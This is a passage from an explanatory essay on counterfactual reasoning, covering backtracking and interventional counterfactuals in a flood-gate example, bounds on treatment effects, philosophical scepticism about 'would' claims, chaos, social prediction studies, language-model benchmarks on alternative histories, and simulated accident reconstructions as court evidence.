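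The four probabilities add up to 0.284, and the two backgrounds with a warning account for 0.247 of this. So if the gates had been open, the probability of a warning would have been 0.247/0.284, or about 0.87. Computing the counterfactual by intervention instead gives a probability of 0.

Both methods imply that the town would have stayed dry, but for different reasons. Under the intervention, the gates hold back the storm that actually happened. Redrawing the background values discards everything the inquiry found about that night, so the probability of a storm is 0.61, the same as for someone who sees open gates on an unknown night. That leaves a 39 per cent chance that there was no storm and that the council ruined the crops needlessly.

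### What counts as a small change

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also suggest a weighting that can take account of both prior probability and closeness to the actual background:

*P*ᴮ(*u*\* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*u*\*)^α × exp(−β *d*(*u*\*, *u*))

Here *d* measures the distance between the two backgrounds, and α and β set how much prior probability and closeness matter. For the river gates, we can let *d* be the number of background variables that change.

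If α = 1, the probability of a warning is

0.247 / (0.248 + 0.036 *e*^(−2β))

This is 0.87 when β = 0 (the fresh redraw), rises to 0.98 when β = 1, and approaches 0.996 as β grows. Staying close to the actual night makes the actual forecast less likely, which may be surprising. The likeliest way to have open gates without a warning was a calm night with an override, and that requires changing all three variables.

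If α = 0, only the number of changes matters. An override is then as close as a corrected forecast, although it is much rarer. The probability of a warning is 2/(3 + *e*^(−2β)), which is 0.64 when β = 1 and never exceeds two-thirds. In 2015, the psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed another weighting to model how people reason. It keeps each background variable at its actual value with probability *s* and otherwise redraws it. With *s* = 0.5, the probability of a warning is 0.97.

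All these calculations use the same equations and evidence. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, point out that observational data do not generally determine how to pair an actual background with a supposed one. They propose that the modeller first choose a "scope", the set of background variables that may change, and hold the rest at their actual values. This suits the flood inquiry, in which the river should stay as it was. The table compares several choices.

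| How the gates come to be open | Probability of a warning | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw all background values | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Weight by prior probability and closeness (α = 1, β = 1) | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Weight by closeness alone (α = 0, β = 1) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keep the storm, redraw *N* and *O* | 0.99 | 1 |
| Keep the storm and the forecast error, change only *O* | 0 | 1 |
| Replace the equation for the gates | 0 | 1 |

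The last two rows agree because the override can have the same effect as an intervention. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves more generally that if we can recover the background values uniquely from the observed variables, we can reproduce any counterfactual we could get by intervention by choosing suitable new background values. In that setting, interventions are a special case of backtracking.

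But backtracking sometimes gives no answer. If the council always followed the forecast, the model would have no override, and no background could produce open gates without a warning. An inquiry could not then use this method to find out what would have happened if the council had received the same forecast and opened the gates anyway. If the model includes the override, backtracking gives an answer, but drawing the background afresh makes that answer useless. Given no warning and open gates, the probability of a storm is 0.001/0.037, or about 3 per cent, so the council would probably have opened the gates on a calm night. An intervention keeps the storm and can always make the supposition true.

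In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) consider cases where several actual backgrounds could explain the evidence, as when the inquiry has lost the forecast. They move the probabilities of these backgrounds onto backgrounds that make the supposition true, keeping the average squared distance as small as possible. In effect, each actual background moves to the nearest suitable one. This way, no one has to specify a full backtracking conditional, but someone still has to choose the distance. In the river example, correcting the forecast, removing the storm and adding an override each take one change. Unless we count some changes as larger than others, the probability of a warning could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

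### Effects and explanations

The two methods agree about the flood in the river example, but they disagree in an example of Pearl's, in which a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. We want to know whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not shot. If we intervene on the first rifleman alone, the second still shoots and the prisoner dies. If we keep every equation, the first rifleman can fail to shoot only if the captain gave no signal, which means that the court gave no order. The second rifleman then does not shoot either, and the prisoner lives.

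Von Kügelgen and colleagues think each answer suits a different purpose. They cite experiments in which people mostly did not backtrack when asked about the effects of a supposed event, but did so more often when asked about its causes. The same distinction applies to explanations of decisions by AI systems. An applicant who wants to get a loan needs to know what would follow if she raised her income, including any effect on her savings, so her question calls for an intervention. If she wants to understand why the system refused her, it may be more useful to know what sort of background would have led it to accept her.

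Backtracking has a serious limitation as a way to judge a decision by its effects, as von Kügelgen and colleagues themselves prove. Suppose two variables always have the same value. The first may copy the second, the second may copy the first, or both may copy a background variable. An intervention gives different results in these three cases, but backtracking gives the same results because it uses only the values that the equations produce from each background. It therefore cannot show whether the gates affect the flood or are merely correlated with it. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) uses backtracking in measures of effects that researchers normally define by intervention, but its subject is how individuals respond to changed circumstances.

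Backtracking is more promising for diagnosis, and researchers can now compute it for complex data. In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) use neural networks to recover the background values behind an image, then look for nearby values that make the supposition true. When they ask what a handwritten digit would have looked like if its strokes had been more intense, the new digit is also thicker, because thickness and intensity go together in the data.

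Two recent papers aim to make the choice of method less fundamental. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) puts two or more worlds in a single probability distribution and lets the modeller decide how much information they share. The worlds can range from independent, as when we redraw the whole background, to completely matching. The paper's example is a student who skipped a revision class and failed an exam. We can ask whether she would have passed if somebody had forced her to attend, which Pearl's method answers, or if we had observed her attending, which backtracking answers. We can also ask how likely it is that she would pass if she attended and fail if she did not, which potential outcomes answer. The framework covers all three questions and also allows causal loops, such as those between supply and demand. But the modeller must still specify what the worlds share,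 which the data don't determine.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) generalises a definition of when one event caused another. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so a simple counterfactual test does not count her throw as a cause. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if that had still been true without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have stayed whole. Roughly, *A* caused *B* if both happened and there is some actual fact such that, if *A* had not happened and that fact had still held, *B* would not have happened. A further condition requires *A* to be minimal. The paper shows that the definition works with any account of counterfactuals that meets some basic requirements, including Lewis's and accounts that backtrack. The definition therefore has the faults of whichever account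 is used with it.

### Several choices in a row

Most disasters follow a series of decisions. Suppose an operator can open the gates for an hour at a time, and each hour of opening lowers the river by one metre. The river starts at 2 metres, and the town floods above 3.5. The operator keeps the gates shut for three hours while the river rises to 2.6, 3.4 and then 3.9 metres. We can infer that the inflow added 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 metres. If we keep these amounts but have the operator open the gates in any one of the three hours, the river ends at 2.9 metres and the town never floods.

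*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for finding such alternatives. At each step, a decision-maker observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends partly on chance. The method infers what it can about the role of chance from each observed step. It then searches for the choices that would have produced the highest total reward while differing from the actual ones in at most *k* steps. This limit keeps the alternative close to what happened, so a doctor, for example, can review the few steps where a different treatment might have helped.

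The search works backwards from the last step. Let *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) be the best expected reward over the last *r* steps, starting from state *s* with at most *c* changes left. If *a* is the action actually taken at that point, *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) is the larger of:

- *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s*′, *r* − 1, *c*), for keeping the actual action;
- the highest value of *R*(*s*, *b*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *b*) *h*(*s*′, *r* − 1, *c* − 1) among the other actions *b*, for using up one change.

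*R* is the immediate reward, each sum covers the possible next states *s*′, and *P* is the probability of *s*′ given what actually happened at that step. If the number of states is finite, a computer can calculate these values in polynomial time. Several counterfactual histories may remain possible, so the result is a rule for choosing an action in each state that might have arisen.

Quantities such as blood pressure or the height of a river vary continuously. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, assume that each observed step reveals the exact value of the chance element, as the inflow did above. If *g* is the equation for the next state, and the actual step went from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ after action *a*ₜ, then the inferred value is

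*u*ₜ = *g*⁻¹(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

A different state *s* and action *a* would have led to *g*(*s*, *a*, *u*ₜ), so each sequence of actions would have led to exactly one history. But finding the best sequence is harder than in the discrete case. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Their search method explores promising sequences first and is guaranteed to find the best one if there is a limit on how strongly differences between states can affect the next state and the reward. They report that it was efficient on critical care records.

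The best alternative sequence relies on hindsight. In the river example, the search uses the inflow in the third hour to judge a choice made in the first, when the operator could not have known it. The result can show a reviewer where to look, but it does not establish that anyone acted carelessly. Tsirtsis (2025), in *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, treats responsibility as a separate question. He built a model that uses counterfactual simulations to predict how observers divide responsibility between a human and an AI system, and compared its predictions with people's judgements about simulated journeys in semi-autonomous cars.

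### What perfect experiments leave open

All these calculations assume that we know the equations. We can learn from experiments how often each outcome follows each decision, but several sets of equations may fit those results and still imply different counterfactual outcomes in a particular case. This is a problem of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it.

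Suppose a perfect randomised trial shows that 60 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 50 per cent recover without it. A patient is helped if she would recover only with the treatment, and harmed if she would recover only without it. The trial is compatible with each of these populations of 100 patients:

| | Recover either way | Helped | Harmed | Recover neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
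| Fewest helped | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Outcomes independent | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Most helped | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

In every row, 60 patients recover with the treatment and 50 without it. A larger trial could not show which row is correct, because no patient can be observed both with and without the treatment. The treatment may therefore help anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent of patients and harm anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent.

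To find the limits in general, let *p*₁ be the proportion who recover with the treatment, *p*₀ the proportion who recover without it, and *h* the proportion helped. Everyone who is helped recovers with the treatment, so *h* cannot exceed *p*₁. None of them recovers without it, so *h* cannot exceed 1 − *p*₀ either. The proportion helped minus the proportion harmed must equal *p*₁ − *p*₀, and neither proportion can be negative. So

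max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)

and the proportion harmed is *h* − (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The range can be even wider for a particular patient. Half of the untreated group did not recover. For a patient in that half, the probability that she would have recovered with treatment is *h*/0.5, which lies between 20 and 100 per cent. For a treated patient who did not recover, the probability that she would have recovered without treatment lies between 0 and 100 per cent.

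Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the treatment never harms anyone, it helps exactly 10 per cent. If whether a patient would recover with the treatment is independent of whether she would recover without it, the proportion helped is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. Neither assumption follows from the overall results.

Data on subgroups can narrow the range without either assumption. Suppose half the patients have a genetic marker. Among them, 90 per cent recover with the treatment and 20 per cent without it. Among the others, the figures are 30 and 80 per cent. The overall recovery rates are still 60 and 50 per cent, but if we apply the formula to each group and average the results, the treatment helps between 35 and 50 per cent of all patients and harms between 25 and 40 per cent. The overall results were consistent with the assumption that the treatment never harms anyone, but the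 subgroup data rule it out.

Tsirtsis and colleagues face the same problem when they infer the chance element in each step of a sequence. They use Michael Oberst and David Sontag's Gumbel-Max model, in which every possible next state gets a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random term, and the state with the highest score occurs. Under this model, a different action could have led to a different state only if it would have raised that state's probability relative to that of the state that occurred. In the trial, treatment makes recovery more likely and failure less likely. The model therefore implies that anyone who recovered without the treatment would also have recovered with it, so the treatment harms nobody and helps exactly 10 per cent, the lowest figure consistent with the trial. This assumption may be reasonable for some treatments, but a doctor who uses the search should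 know that its results depend on it.

The same problem arises with continuous outcomes. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez cite a proof that, if the chance element has several dimensions, models of their general kind can have identical transition probabilities but imply different counterfactuals. In their experiments, they use a narrower class of models in which each component of the state has its own chance element, and they prove that models in this class with identical transition probabilities also imply identical counterfactuals. They also assume that no hidden factor affects both the decisions and the outcomes.

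For the flooded town, the range may be narrow enough to be useful. In the model, the town never floods when the gates are open and floods on 20 per cent of nights when they are shut. The upper and lower limits are then equal, and opening the gates would have saved the town on every night when it flooded with them shut. If the channel sometimes fails, so that the town floods on 5 per cent of nights even with the gates open, then opening them prevents a flood on between 15 and 20 per cent of nights. If the only evidence about a particular night is that the town flooded with the gates shut, the probability that opening them would have saved it is between 75 and 100 per cent.

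## Why alternative timelines are hard to simulate

A model with three background variables is enough to work out whether opening the gates would have kept the town dry. People often want to know much more, such as whether the bakery by the river would still be in business a year later and whether the same people would sit on the council. Answering these questions would require simulating an alternative timeline, the whole course of events that would have followed a different choice. But there may not be exactly one such timeline.

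### Is there one timeline?

Conditional excluded middle implies that there is a single timeline that would have happened if people had chosen differently. By this principle, it is either true that the bakery would have survived or true that it would not have. Every other question about the year after the flood also has a true answer, and together the answers describe that timeline.

Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* discusses two stories from Stalnaker that cast doubt on whether there is always a fact about what would have happened. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but somebody runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed.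 Stalnaker thought that neither is right unless some further fact makes one of the counterfactuals true. He could still keep conditional excluded middle, the principle that either the coin would have landed heads or it would have landed tails, by treating each claim as indeterminate. The coin lands one way or the other in whichever world we pick, but nothing determines which world to pick.

Hájek thinks that both claims in the second story are false. If the toss is really a matter of chance, there is no particular way it would have turned out. Even if the coin is so biased that the chance of tails is one in a million, "if we had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is false, because it might have landed tails.

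The argument about coins also applies to almost everything else. Quantum mechanics seems to imply that when one billiard ball strikes another, it has a tiny chance of passing straight through. So it is false that if the cue ball had hit the eight ball, the eight ball would have started rolling. By the same reasoning, it is false that the town would have stayed dry if the council had opened the gates. Hájek concludes that most counterfactuals people assert are false, although it is often reasonable to assert them.

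An obvious reply is that a very high chance is good enough. Hájek answers with a coin that has a 0.999999 chance of heads and that nobody tosses. Suppose somebody had tossed it 100 million times. If a high chance is good enough, the first toss would have landed heads, and so would the second, and so would every other toss. It follows that all 100 million would have landed heads. But the chance of that is

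0.999999^100,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

and we should expect about 100 tails. By the same standard, then, the coin would *not* have landed heads every time. Raising the standard doesn't help, because we can always imagine a more biased coin and more tosses. The argument relies on agglomeration, the principle that if B would have been true and C would have been true, then both would have been true together. Stalnaker and Lewis both accept agglomeration, so Hájek blames the idea that a high chance is good enough.

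He has another argument, from imprecision, which does not depend on chance. "If the council had opened the gates" leaves open whether the crew would have opened them fully at ten o'clock or halfway at two in the morning. If the town would have flooded in some of these cases, it is hard to see what makes "the town would have stayed dry" true.

### Unknown, unsettled or merely probable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of the many replies to Hájek's conclusion. Karen Lewis argues that people who assert an ordinary counterfactual are ignoring remote quantum possibilities, so what they say is true in that conversation. Critics ask whether it is also true, in that conversation, that there would have been a tiny chance of something strange happening. If it is false, that contradicts physics. If it is true, it must be compatible with denying that the strange thing might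 have happened, which is hard to believe.

Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, accepts that there are facts about how chancy processes would have turned out. These facts are primitive, meaning that nothing more basic explains them, and nobody can observe them. On his view, even if the town might have flooded with the gates open, it can still be true that it would have stayed dry, but we cannot know it. Hájek's *Contra counterfactism* (2020) objects that such views imply an exact number of heads for 1,000 coin tosses that nobody made, although even the most likely number, 500, had only about a 2.5 per cent chance if the coin is fair. These primitive facts would determine a single timeline, but no simulation could identify it, because we cannot measure anything that would distinguish it from the others.

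Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, finds a problem in the sceptical argument itself. He reconstructs it from two principles. First, if there would have been some chance of a flood, there could have been a flood. Second, if there could have been a flood, it is not true that the town would have stayed dry. Both seem obvious, but together they cause trouble even for sceptics. Consider whether a coin can land heads while there is some chance that it does not:

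- If it can, suppose that it does. On that supposition, it lands heads. But there is also some chance that it does not, so by the first principle it could fail to land heads, and by the second it is not true that it lands heads.
- If it cannot, landing heads requires there to be no chance of tails. An untossed coin that would have had some chance of heads could have landed heads, so it could have had no chance of tails. By the second principle, it is then not true that it would have had some chance of tails. So no coin would have had some chance of each.

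Kocurek responds by distinguishing truth from settled truth, which requires a chance of 1. The two principles then show only that it is not *settled* that the town would have stayed dry. Similarly, before a coin toss, it is not settled that the coin will land heads, but that does not make the prediction false. Hájek points out that the toss eventually settles the prediction, whereas nothing ever settles the counterfactual. Kocurek accepts this difference but doubts that it makes the counterfactual false.

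People who have to judge a decision can avoid much of this dispute by stating the chance in the consequent. "If the council had opened the gates, the chance of a flood would have been 5 per cent" can be true even if Hájek is right about bare "would" claims. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is true if the chance of a flood given open gates was 5 per cent shortly before it was settled that the gates would stay shut. "Shortly before" is vague, and the chance may have changed during the evening, but a claim like this is precise enough to compare the two choices. It also gives the simulator the more reasonable task of finding the range of possible timelines and their probabilities.

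### Small errors in the starting state

If physics is deterministic and we specify exactly how and when the gates open, each starting state leads to just one timeline. But nobody knows the starting state exactly. Gauges measure the river at a few bridges, and an engineer has to estimate the flow between them and how much more rain the soil upstream could have absorbed. She can infer some of this from what happened that night, but many combinations of values fit the record.

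How much this matters depends on how close the outcome is to a threshold. Suppose the town floods when the river exceeds 3.5 metres, and her best estimate of the peak with the gates open is 3.3 metres. If her errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the chance of a flood is about 16 per cent. If better gauges halved the standard deviation and left the estimate unchanged, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent.

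In chaotic systems such as the weather, errors also grow. Dorr used this growth to argue that a tiny difference in the past could lead to a different vote, but it is an obstacle to anyone who wants to know what would have happened afterwards. As an illustration, let errors double every 1.5 days. An initial error *e*₀, measured as a fraction of the full range of possible weather, grows after *t* days to

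*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/1.5)

until it fills the range and the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season. An error of one part in a million needs about 20 doublings to do this, which takes about 30 days. Halving the initial error buys only another 1.5 days, and to forecast for a second month we would have to make it a million times smaller again.

The real atmosphere may be even less predictable. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less time than the one before. If the first halving of measurement error added 1.5 days and each further halving added half as much time as the last, infinitely many halvings would add only 3 days in total.

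A different choice also disturbs the weather. A crew driving out to the gates stirs the air, and the difference this makes between the actual and supposed worlds grows like any other error. At the illustrative rate, a difference of one part in a trillion grows to the full range of possible values in about 60 days. After that, we can't use the actual weather to infer the weather on a particular day in the supposed world. If it rained on the town's summer fair, months after the flood, we can't say whether it would have rained that day if the gates had been open, only how often it rains there in summer.

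The engineer can still say where the water would have gone by morning, because a few hours is much shorter than the doubling time and friction in a channel tends to damp small disturbances. Chaos is a much greater problem for questions about the following year.

### People who copy one another

People's reactions to one another can also make timelines diverge. We can rarely watch the same society develop more than once, but in 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment that came close. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The other visitors were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times people in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads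 and developed independently of the others.

The independent group's downloads showed how much people liked each song when they could not copy anyone. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. A song called "Lockdown" ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. One version of the experiment listed the songs in random order. Another listed them by popularity, which made earlier choices more influential and increased both the gap between hits and failures and the differences between worlds.

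When the researchers split the independent group at random, the two halves differed less than the worlds did, which suggests that the variation between worlds didn't come only from having different people in each. Someone who saw only the world where "Lockdown" came first might have attributed its success to its quality. Even a simulator with accurate data on every visitor's taste could get the ranking wrong if it made small errors in predicting the first few downloads.

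Individual lives are also hard to predict, even with a lot of information. The Fragile Families study followed children born in large American cities around 2000. In a challenge whose results appeared in 2020, Salganik and many colleagues gave research teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The teams also received outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half. The six outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training.

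The organisers scored the predictions for families the teams had not seen by

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the actual outcome, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average outcome in the data given to the teams. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. Of the 160 teams that submitted predictions, the best scored only about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error, measured by the root mean square, is only about 11 per cent smaller than if the team had predicted the average every time. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best submissions.

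These teams were predicting events that actually happened. Predicting how one child's life would have gone if her mother had kept her job is at least as hard. Researchers can still estimate the average effect of losing a job accurately, as in a medical trial, without being able to predict any individual's outcome. The teams used the methods of 2017, and later methods may do better, but they cannot recover events that nobody recorded.

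### A simulator inside the world

A simulator faces a further difficulty if it is part of the world it simulates. Suppose an AI system knows everything about a river. A nearby town will flood unless the council opens the floodgates, and the council will open them if the system forecasts a flood and keep them shut otherwise. The town will then stay dry if the system forecasts a flood and flood if it doesn't, so either forecast will be wrong despite the system's complete knowledge of the river. The system can avoid the problem by forecasting what will happen under each choice, which is also more useful to the council.

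If people respond more gradually, a forecast can take their response into account. Suppose the system announces that a proportion *p* of residents will leave town. Suppose also that a higher forecast makes more residents stay because they worry about traffic, so that the proportion who actually leave is 0.9 − 0.8*p*. The forecast is correct if *p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. With other patterns of response, several forecasts might each come true if announced. The system would then help determine what happened by choosing which one to announce.

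The same problem affects simulations of what would have happened after a different choice. If the council had opened the gates, the system would have made different forecasts in the following weeks, and people would have acted on them. To simulate those weeks in full detail, the system would have to simulate itself, including its simulation of itself, and so on. In practice, it has to use a simplified description of its own behaviour.

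### Comparing many runs

Nobody can check a simulated alternative against what it simulates, because the alternative never happened, whereas we can check a weather forecast by waiting. If a simulator predicts actual events well, that is some evidence that it is sound. But two models can fit all the available data and still imply different counterfactuals, which is known as the identification problem.

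Climate scientists who attribute extreme weather to human emissions deal with some of these difficulties by comparing many simulations instead of looking for a single timeline. In a common design, they run a climate model many times with greenhouse gases at their actual levels, changing the starting state slightly each time, then do the same with the levels expected without human emissions. Small differences grow, so no run reproduces the actual weather day by day. The scientists compare how often each set of runs produces an event at least as extreme as the one that occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists this work among the uses of counterfactuals based on interventions.

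For example, a certain level of flooding might occur in 40 of 1,000 runs with emissions and 10 of 1,000 runs without them. With *p*₁ = 0.04 and *p*₀ = 0.01, emissions have made such floods four times as likely, and the fraction of the risk attributable to them is

1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ = 0.75

The probability that a particular flood would not have happened without emissions could be anywhere from 75 to 100 per cent, because the limits that apply to a medical trial apply here too. It is exactly 75 per cent if emissions never prevent a flood. The estimate of *p*₀ is also rough, because a count of 10 could easily have been 7 or 13 by chance.

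Running the model many times makes the result depend less on any one starting state, but every run uses the same equations. If the model makes storms move too slowly, another thousand runs will repeat the mistake. Scientists can compare the runs that include emissions with recent weather records, but they have no records of a present day without emissions. Records from before most of the emissions provide only a partial check on the runs that leave them out.

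An engineer can also use ensembles for the flooded town. She could run her river model 1,000 times with the gates shut and 1,000 times with them open, using rainfall and flow that fit that night's measurements. Over a few hours, two runs that start from the same state would differ little except through the effect of the gates, so she can compare them in pairs and count how often opening the gates changed whether the town flooded. Over several months, the paired runs would diverge for unrelated reasons, and comparing them would no longer isolate the effect of the gates. The same problem complicates the choice of a baseline for an AI system's effects.

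### Staying close to familiar cases

Even without a formal model, people find some counterfactuals much easier to judge than others. *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) compares three questions: what would have happened if someone had put her hand in the fire for several seconds, if the American government had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, and if there had been no gravity.

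In this model, a hypothesis is a set of possible histories, such as all those in which objects put in a fire burn, and each hypothesis has a weight. To judge a counterfactual, we discard the hypotheses that actual events have refuted and those incompatible with the supposed history. For each outcome, we then add up the weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict it. For a hand put in a fire, nearly all the remaining hypotheses predict a burn, because people have often seen what fire does. For a world without gravity, no observation has tested any of the relevant hypotheses, so their weights remain arbitrary.

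The rescue of Lehman Brothers falls in between. The crisis of 1929 resembled that of 2008 in some ways, but such crises are rare, and these two are not independent because the first affected the course of the second. We can therefore argue sensibly about the effects of a rescue but cannot be certain of them. The flooded town raises questions of both kinds. Engineers have seen many rivers flow into many channels, so predicting the effect of opening the gates that night is more like predicting what happens to a hand in the fire. Predicting the fate of the bakery is more like predicting the effects of rescuing Lehman Brothers, because it depends on customers, lenders and competitors who would all have reacted to one another.

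Di Tillio and colleagues prove that adding well-supported counterfactuals to our data, as though we had observed them, does not improve the predictions of someone who already draws every logical consequence of her beliefs. People do not draw every consequence, so working through a simulated flood may help them notice something they had overlooked, but it cannot replace measurements of another real flood.

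### Language models and open questions

Language models can write an alternative history in seconds, but Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) warn in their survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, that high scores on a benchmark called CRASS do not show that the models can handle long contexts, several interacting events or factors that nobody observed. They report that advanced models do very well on CRASS, but its questions are simple. A typical one gives a single premise and asks what would have happened if it had been false.

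Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested six models on harder questions. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open questions, which they selected from 611 candidates and reworded where necessary. The candidates came from sources such as the *xkcd What If* website and a forum for alternative history. Of the final questions, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two. None has a single correct answer, so Wang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4, to give each answer two scores:

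- *Causal links.* GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into separate claims and identifies the causal links between them. The score is the percentage of links that the answer clearly states, in the right direction.
- *Coverage.* GPT-5.4 marks the answer out of ten on criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise, explains the main mechanisms and admits uncertainty. The score is the average mark as a percentage.

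The final score is the average of the two.

| Model | Causal links | Coverage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

The same models answered between 77 and 86 per cent of questions correctly on CounterBench, a benchmark of formal counterfactual problems with definite answers.

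Wang and colleagues then classified the faults in answers that scored below 60. The most common fault for every model was a causal gap, where the answer moves from one event to another without enough support. Causal gaps appeared in 49 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Depending on the model, 37 to 55 per cent of weak answers broke up into disconnected chains of events, 19 to 57 per cent left out important mechanisms, and 15 to 39 per cent drifted away from the premise, for example by returning to assumptions that hold only in the actual world.

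One question was what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. The answer that Wang and colleagues print is sensible about the likely effects, but it scored only 3 out of 10 on the first criterion because it never explained what earlier change in attitudes or military policy would have led the armed forces to accept women as combat pilots.

All six models did better on science and technology than on history and society, as we would expect if questions are easier when they are closer to well-understood cases. However, part of this gap may come from how the models were prompted. GPT-5.5's causal-link score was 73 on science and 57 on history. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt designed for causal reasoning, the science score fell to 64 and the history score rose to 68, while the overall score rose by only 2.6 points. In the main test, the models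 received a short instruction to answer carefully and directly, and did not see the marking criteria. They might have supplied some of the missing mechanisms if asked.

The scoring seems fairly reliable. The final scores correlated at 0.83 with human judgements, compared with 0.94 between human judges, and a judge from a different developer ranked the six models in the same order. But the scores measure whether an explanation is coherent and thorough, not whether it is true. An answer could overestimate how much water the channel can carry, and so be wrong about the flood, but still score highly because it explains every step clearly. The exact scores will also soon be out of date, because developers have already released stronger models.

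### Simulated accidents as evidence

A convincing but wrong simulation of what would have happened could do more harm than a wrong written answer, especially in court. Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, in *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, discuss AI systems that would reconstruct an event from video, sound and testimony, then show how it could have gone differently. When they wrote in 2023, no single system did all of this, but they thought developers would naturally combine the parts.

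The main example is a car that hits a pedestrian. The system first collects evidence such as security camera footage and witness statements. It then builds a moving three-dimensional reconstruction, which might show that the driver was doing 40 miles per hour. Finally, it changes a detail, such as the car's speed, and reruns the scene.

Developers can test the reconstruction. If several cameras recorded the accident, they can withhold the footage from one and see whether the system predicts it correctly from the others. They can also show the system the first part of a video and compare its prediction with the rest. But these tests only cover what actually happened, so a system could pass them all and still be wrong about how the pedestrian would have reacted to a slower car.

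The user also has to decide what "if the driver had not been speeding" means. Kirfel and colleagues suggest changing the speed only as much as necessary, and only from the point where the speed limit begins. Where there is no clear limit, the system could use a normal speed or try several. These choices can change the simulation's result.

Suppose the pedestrian stepped out 30 metres in front of the car, which was travelling at 40 miles per hour. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 41 metres to stop. At 25 miles per hour it needs only about 20, so it would have stopped in time if it had been in the same place. But if the driver had slowed to 25 at a junction 200 metres earlier, the car would have been about 105 metres away when the pedestrian stepped out. If he had driven from the junction at 60, he would already have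 passed her. A simulation could therefore show accurately that driving faster would have prevented the accident. This is no defence, because a driver has a duty to keep to a safe speed, and he could not have known that speeding up would get him past her in time.

The pedestrian, too, could have avoided the accident by waiting, walking faster or taking another street, and the driver's lawyers could show the jury a video of each. Kirfel and colleagues worry that these videos would make her look negligent without evidence that she was. They recommend simulating only behaviour that would have been reasonable for that person in that place, taking account of any disability and of how quickly people can react. A system may also fill in missing details with stereotypes, for instance by making a young pedestrian careless in every version because she was looking at her phone in the real one. The researchers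 therefore suggest replacing people with featureless figures when simulating alternatives.

Realistic video is also persuasive, and jurors may forget how much of it is guesswork. Kirfel and colleagues propose showing several simulations in order of likelihood, each with a measure of its uncertainty. They would give both sides equal access to the system and let each run the other's simulation with different assumptions, which would help expose a result that depends on one doubtful assumption. But before anyone ran a simulation, the court would still need to decide which alternatives were relevant. Otherwise, either side could keep trying alternatives until one made the other side look responsible.

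## Counting harm against what would have happened

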